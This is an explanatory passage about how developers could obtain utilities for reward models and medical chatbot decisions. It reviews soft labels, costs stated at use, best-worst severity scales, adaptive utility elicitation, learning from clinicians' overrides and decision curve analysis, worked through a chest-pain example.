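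Nearly all of these studies judge reward models by how often they pick the better answer, which is an ordinal test. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a cardinal test, which correlates the size of the true gap between each pair of answers with the size of the gap in the model's scores, ignoring which answer is better. A correlation of 1 means the model has learned the relative sizes perfectly, and 0 means it has learned nothing about them. The true gaps are known only in simulations. For real answers, a developer could have several annotators value a few hundred held-out pairs and use their averages instead. This would show whether the model had learned the annotators' numbers, but not whether those numbers were right.

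## Getting utilities without asking every annotator

The advice in the chest-pain case depends on the probability of a heart attack and on how many times worse it is to miss one than to make a needless trip to hospital. It may be better to get that ratio from a few people who have time to think than to train on thousands of annotators' guesses at it. Annotators could then be asked something easier.

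| Approach | What annotators supply | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Probabilities | A panel that answers for its choices |
| Utilities stated at use | Nothing, or probabilities | The user, or the organisation running the model |
| Severity scale | Choices of the most and least harmful mistakes | The judges, and whoever sets the scale |
| Similar people | Full utilities, from one group, once | That group, plus a few answers from each user |
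| Overrides | Nothing beyond their ordinary work | Clinicians who reject a recommendation |
| Decision curves | The correct diagnosis | Whoever reads the results |

### Probabilities from annotators, utilities from a panel

A doctor who annotates the chest-pain case could give only a soft label, reflux 90% and heart attack 10%, while a panel appointed by the health service would set and publish the four utilities. The panel could use long interviews, repeat tests and cross-checks that would be too expensive for 25,000 items, although someone still has to decide whose values it should represent. The developer can also check the doctors' probabilities against events, which isn't possible with utilities. If 1,000 users get a label of 10% for heart attack, about 100 of them should turn out to be having one.

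Ordinary labels can hide a risk however many annotators there are. If every doctor thinks reflux is the most likely diagnosis but puts the chance of a heart attack at 10%, they all choose "reflux", and heart attack gets no votes. To try to avoid this loss with images, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 people to label 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Each person gave the most likely category and its probability, could add a second, and ticked any categories that were definitely wrong. Their answers produced 6,200 soft labels, about six per image. An earlier dataset was built by asking about 51 people per image for a single category each and counting the votes.

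Image classifiers trained on the two datasets performed about equally well. On a measure of how badly a classifier's probabilities fit people's labels for new images, classifiers trained on six soft labels per image scored 1.37, those trained on 51 votes scored 1.33, and those trained on ordinary single labels scored 2.03. The soft labels needed about 8.5 times fewer annotators but more total time. Each soft label took a median of 32 seconds, against 1.8 seconds for a vote, which adds up to about 192 seconds per image for six people and 92 seconds for 51. The method is therefore useful to a developer who can find six cardiologists but not 51, as long as the six have the time.

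The percentages may have added little. When Collins and colleagues ignored them and split the weight equally between the two categories a person named, the score was 1.30, compared with 1.28 when they used everything. That difference is well within the margin of error. An equal split would be useless for chest pain, because it would turn a 10% chance of a heart attack into 50%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that annotators can tell 5% from 10%, which they need to do when the threshold is 6.7%.

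A mistake by the panel affects every user. If the panel sets the ratio at 14 when 7 would be right, the threshold is 6.7% instead of 12.5%. But a published ratio is easier to find and dispute than a value judgement spread across thousands of rankings.

### Utilities stated when the model is used

A developer doesn't have to choose the utilities before training if the model can take them as an input. The health service and the writing tool from the earlier example could then share one model, and each could supply its own utilities for errors such as a wrong dose or a clumsy letter.

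*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small language models can learn to use stated costs. The researchers turned records from 20 public datasets, in areas such as medicine, finance and education, into 200 short written cases. In one, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses. The model first estimated the probability that the student would drop out, with no mention of costs. In a new conversation, the researchers gave it the same facts, plus a cost of 100 for giving unneeded support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then dropped out. The model estimated the probability again and decided whether to intervene. With these costs, intervening has the lower expected cost when the probability of dropping out is above 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9.1%. The researchers varied the costs and described each problem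 in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase and as a bet.

Before training, when the six models (2 to 12 billion parameters) answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their probabilities also moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points when the stakes were introduced, after allowing for random variation. A model that shifts its probability this way counts the stakes twice, once in the probability and again in the decision threshold. Earlier tests found the largest commercial models fairly coherent, so these failures may mostly affect organisations that have to run a small model on their own computers.

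Yamin and colleagues then trained each model, without annotators, on its own original probabilities paired with the decisions that followed from them. The shifts in probability fell to 2 to 12 points, and the models gave contradictory answers less often, including in subject areas the training had not covered. Models that wrote out the calculation did best, and three of them made errors on fewer than 2% of problems with familiar descriptions.

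The models had more trouble with new kinds of description. When training had left out a whole type, such as bets and trades, the models that answered directly still contradicted themselves 16% to 43% of the time. Three of the models that wrote out the calculation did worse than they had before training, when the researchers had only asked them to reason step by step. A user who describes their values in an unexpected way could therefore get advice that doesn't follow from those values. The remaining shifts in probability matter too, because a drop of four points would put a user's 10% chance of a heart attack below the 6.7% threshold.

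Most people who ask about chest pain won't say how much they mind a needless trip. To test whether models notice such gaps, the researchers removed one or both costs from half of the problems and replaced them with irrelevant sentences of the same length. Before training, models that answered directly were right about which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of problems. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, but the trained models misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the complete problems. For five of the six models, the most accurate system used one model to check for missing costs and another to make the decisions, with an accuracy of 88% to 99%. A medical chatbot that notices a missing utility could ask the user for it or use a panel's figure instead.

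These tests measure whether a decision follows from the model's own probability, not whether that probability is right. A model that wrongly puts the chance of a heart attack at 1% and tells the user to wait is still coherent. The stated utilities can also be wrong. A frightened user is poorly placed to answer a standard gamble, and framing and anchoring can distort their answer just as they can distort an annotator's. The organisation running the chatbot has more time to think, but it may have other interests, such as reducing visits to its emergency department.

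### A severity scale from comparisons

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, assigned a cost to a wrong answer for each of 15,000 questions without asking anyone for a number. They used best-worst scaling. Each judge saw four questions and chose the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on it. A Bradley-Terry model turned the choices into a score η for each question, and the researchers converted the scores into costs:

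L = 2 × e^(η − median η)

A wrong answer to the median question costs 2, where a correct answer earns 1. The costs run from 0.07 to 105.

Two language models judged each set of four questions. A third joined if they disagreed, and two more could join if there was still no majority. This spares human annotators the work, but the developer has to check whether the models' judgements are reliable and valid. To test this, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. The agreement went beyond a shared view that medical questions are more serious than trivia, because shuffling the models' scores among questions from the same source always lowered the correlation.

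That is encouraging evidence about the order of the mistakes. But it doesn't show whether a judge would make the same choices twice, and people and models could share a mistaken view of which risks are serious. The sizes of the costs are harder to defend, and a correlation between rankings can't test them. Bradley-Terry scores depend on how consistently judges choose, so more consistent judges could double every gap in η. The highest cost would then rise from 105 to about 5,500, even though the harm would be the same.

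Lei and colleagues also chose the median loss of 2, basing it partly on typical estimates of loss aversion, an effect that health researchers try to remove from utilities. A developer could base it on a panel's judgements instead. In the more general formula L = a × e^(bη), the developer would need careful valuations of only two mistakes to find a and b, and could use a third to test whether the formula fits.

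The costs determine when a model should answer and when it should decline. If an unnecessary refusal costs 2 and the model has a probability p of being right, it should answer when

p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L)

Any chance of being right is enough at the median cost of 2, but the model needs about a 97% chance of being right at a cost of 105.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%, but Gemini scored higher on the benchmark overall, 0.82 to 0.73. One reason is that half of the questions have no proper answer, and Gemini declined 92% of those while GPT declined 62%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how willing a model is to decline, as well as on how well it judges which mistakes are serious.

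The researchers also prompted four models to consider the possible harm before answering. Two improved a lot and two barely changed. Reminding the models that they could decline worked better for three of the four. Models may judge severity poorly from a single question, much as people misjudge a quantity when they have nothing to compare it with.

### Borrowing utilities from similar people

If many people want the same thing, a few questions may be enough to tell which group a new person belongs to. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, tried this for prenatal testing. They had 55 complete sets of utilities for 22 possible outcomes, including the birth of a child with Down's syndrome and a miscarriage caused by a test. Their model allowed 18 plans for testing and acting on the results, but only four were best for anyone in the data.

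The researchers grouped the sets of utilities by how much a person would lose by following the plan that was best for someone else. They then wrote yes-or-no questions to place a new patient in a group. These asked whether she preferred one outcome to another, or to a gamble with fixed odds. A teenager needed at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five, whereas a full interview requires finding a point of indifference for each of the 22 outcomes. Errors were larger for 45-year-olds. The researchers suggest this is because miscarriage and Down's syndrome are more likely at that age, so small differences in utility are more likely to change the best plan.

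*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that chooses each question based on the answers so far. It starts with the spread of utilities among earlier patients. It then selects the question whose answer should improve the decision most, updates its estimates, and stops when the expected loss from a wrong recommendation is small enough. In a version with 108 outcomes, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest loss was 0.28, so a short interview could still lead to a poor recommendation for someone with unusual values. A stricter stopping rule required 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to 0.015 or less.

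The program's first question was typically about 0.41 away from the person's point of indifference. Someone who values an outcome at 0.95 can easily say whether they prefer it to a gamble with a 54% chance of the best outcome, even if they couldn't say whether its value is 0.94 or 0.96.

For chest pain, whether to ask anything would depend on the probability of a heart attack. If it is 50%, nearly everyone would want to go to hospital, so an answer is unlikely to change the advice. At 10%, hospital is the better choice if missing a heart attack is more than nine times as bad as a needless trip. It would then be enough to ask, "Would you make nine needless trips to avoid one heart attack at home?"

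Neither study tested its shorter set of questions on new patients. The researchers worked out the answers from utilities they already had, which assumes that those utilities were right and that people would answer the new questions consistently with them. If the original interviews had made everyone seem too cautious, the short version would repeat the error. It could also give the wrong utilities for anyone whose experience differs from the earlier group's. For example, practitioners had noticed that women who know a child with Down's syndrome tend to value that outcome differently.

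### Learning from clinicians' overrides

Clinicians often reject a computer's recommendations. One review found that they overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each override as a preference for the clinician's choice over the computer's. Developers would then get comparisons from experts making real decisions, without paying for annotation.

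Overrides are hard to interpret because clinicians make them for different reasons. They may know something that isn't in the patient's record, disagree about the treatment, lack time, follow a local rule, or lack the skill to carry out the recommendation. Suppose the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital stays for heart failure. An experienced doctor who rejects it because the patient's potassium is too high has judged the treatment, but a nurse practitioner who has never started the drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist may agree that the drug is right. Acceptances can mislead too, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be evaluating them.

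If 35 of 50 clinicians reject the drug because they lack confidence, an ordinary reward model will learn that the drug is a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. To prevent it, they give each clinician's decisions a weight that depends on estimated skill κ, which runs from 0 to 1:

weight = β₀ + β₁ × κ

In a simple weighted vote, the choice of β₀ and β₁ can change the outcome. Suppose the 35 clinicians have a skill of 0.2, the other 15 have a skill of 1, and β₀ is 1. If β₁ is also 1, the rejections add up to 42 and the acceptances to 30, so the drug still loses. If β₁ is 4, the totals are 63 and 75, and the drug wins.

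Skill is also hard to estimate. In the proposal, a clinician counts as skilled if the current reward model predicts their decisions well, so an excellent doctor who disagrees with a mistaken model looks unskilled. Singh and colleagues would use patients' later health as an outside check. But clinicians may override recommendations more often for sicker patients, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the override was wrong. And once the system stops recommending a treatment, it gets no more overrides or acceptances that could show whether stopping was a mistake. The researchers acknowledge these problems and have not yet reported tests of the method.

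Even if the method separated skill from preference perfectly, it would produce rankings, not utilities. Money can also influence clinicians' choices, because a clinic paid per visit has a reason to refer patients. The proposed reward model takes the payment contract as an input and learns the "clinical-economic value" of each action. A developer who wants to know what matters to patients would have to separate that from the clinic's financial interest.

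### Leaving the threshold open

When people can't agree on the utilities, a developer can still check whether the disagreement affects the choice of model. Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, does this by comparing models over a range of thresholds. Yu and colleagues list it as an alternative to asking people for utilities.

Suppose a developer tests two chatbots on 1,000 people with chest pain, of whom 100 are having heart attacks. The cautious chatbot sends 90 of those 100 to hospital, along with 300 people who have reflux. The selective one sends 70 and 60. Annotators supply only the correct diagnosis for each person. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which applies the method to screening for opioid misuse, gives the formula for net benefit:

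Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of heart attacks sent to hospital, FP is the number of needless trips, n is the number of people tested and t is the threshold. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes the weight on harms as an exchange rate, which a developer can find by asking simple questions. At a threshold of 6.7% the rate is 1/14, so 14 needless trips cancel out the benefit of catching one heart attack. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people.

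| Threshold | Missed heart attack compared with a needless trip | Cautious chatbot | Selective chatbot | Send everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times as bad | 83.9 | 68.8 | 81.6 |
| 6.7% | 14 times as bad | 68.6 | 65.7 | 35.7 |
| 10% | 9 times as bad | 56.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 4 times as bad | 15.0 | 55.0 | −125.0 |

The two chatbots tie at a threshold of 1/13, or 7.7%, where missing a heart attack is 12 times as bad as a needless trip. The developer therefore only needs to judge whether the true ratio is above or below 12, and doesn't need an exact utility for any outcome. The cautious chatbot is slightly better at the doctor's ratio of 14, but the selective one is better at the 12.5% threshold given by the doctor's answers on Thursday. A third chatbot that caught 92 heart attacks and caused only 50 needless trips would beat both at every threshold, so the developer could choose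 it without settling the ratio.

These chatbots give fixed advice, so only the exchange rate changes from row to row. If a model gives probabilities instead, the developer also has to recount the heart attacks and needless trips at each threshold, because a lower threshold sends more people to hospital.

*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. A graph of net benefit lets each of them look up the result for their own threshold. But many readers misunderstand these graphs, according to Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. They suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference".

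Someone still has to choose which thresholds to consider. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* concentrates on 5% to 30%, which treats a missed cancer as 19 times (at 5%) to 2.3 times (at 30%) as bad as an unnecessary referral for expert review. The opioid study uses 5% to 50%, and also describes adding up the net benefit over a range to get a single figure. A single figure brings back a hidden value judgement, because it weights every threshold in the range equally. Averaged over thresholds from 5% to 50%, the selective chatbot has a net benefit of 44 and the cautious one −38, but the cautious one is better for anyone whose threshold is below 7.7%.

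This form of the method works for a single yes-or-no decision, where one ratio captures all the values that matter. A chatbot's answer to an open question can go wrong in many ways, some more harmful than others. Decision curves also compare finished models and don't provide numbers to train on. And someone still has to choose a threshold before a chatbot can answer a user with chest pain.
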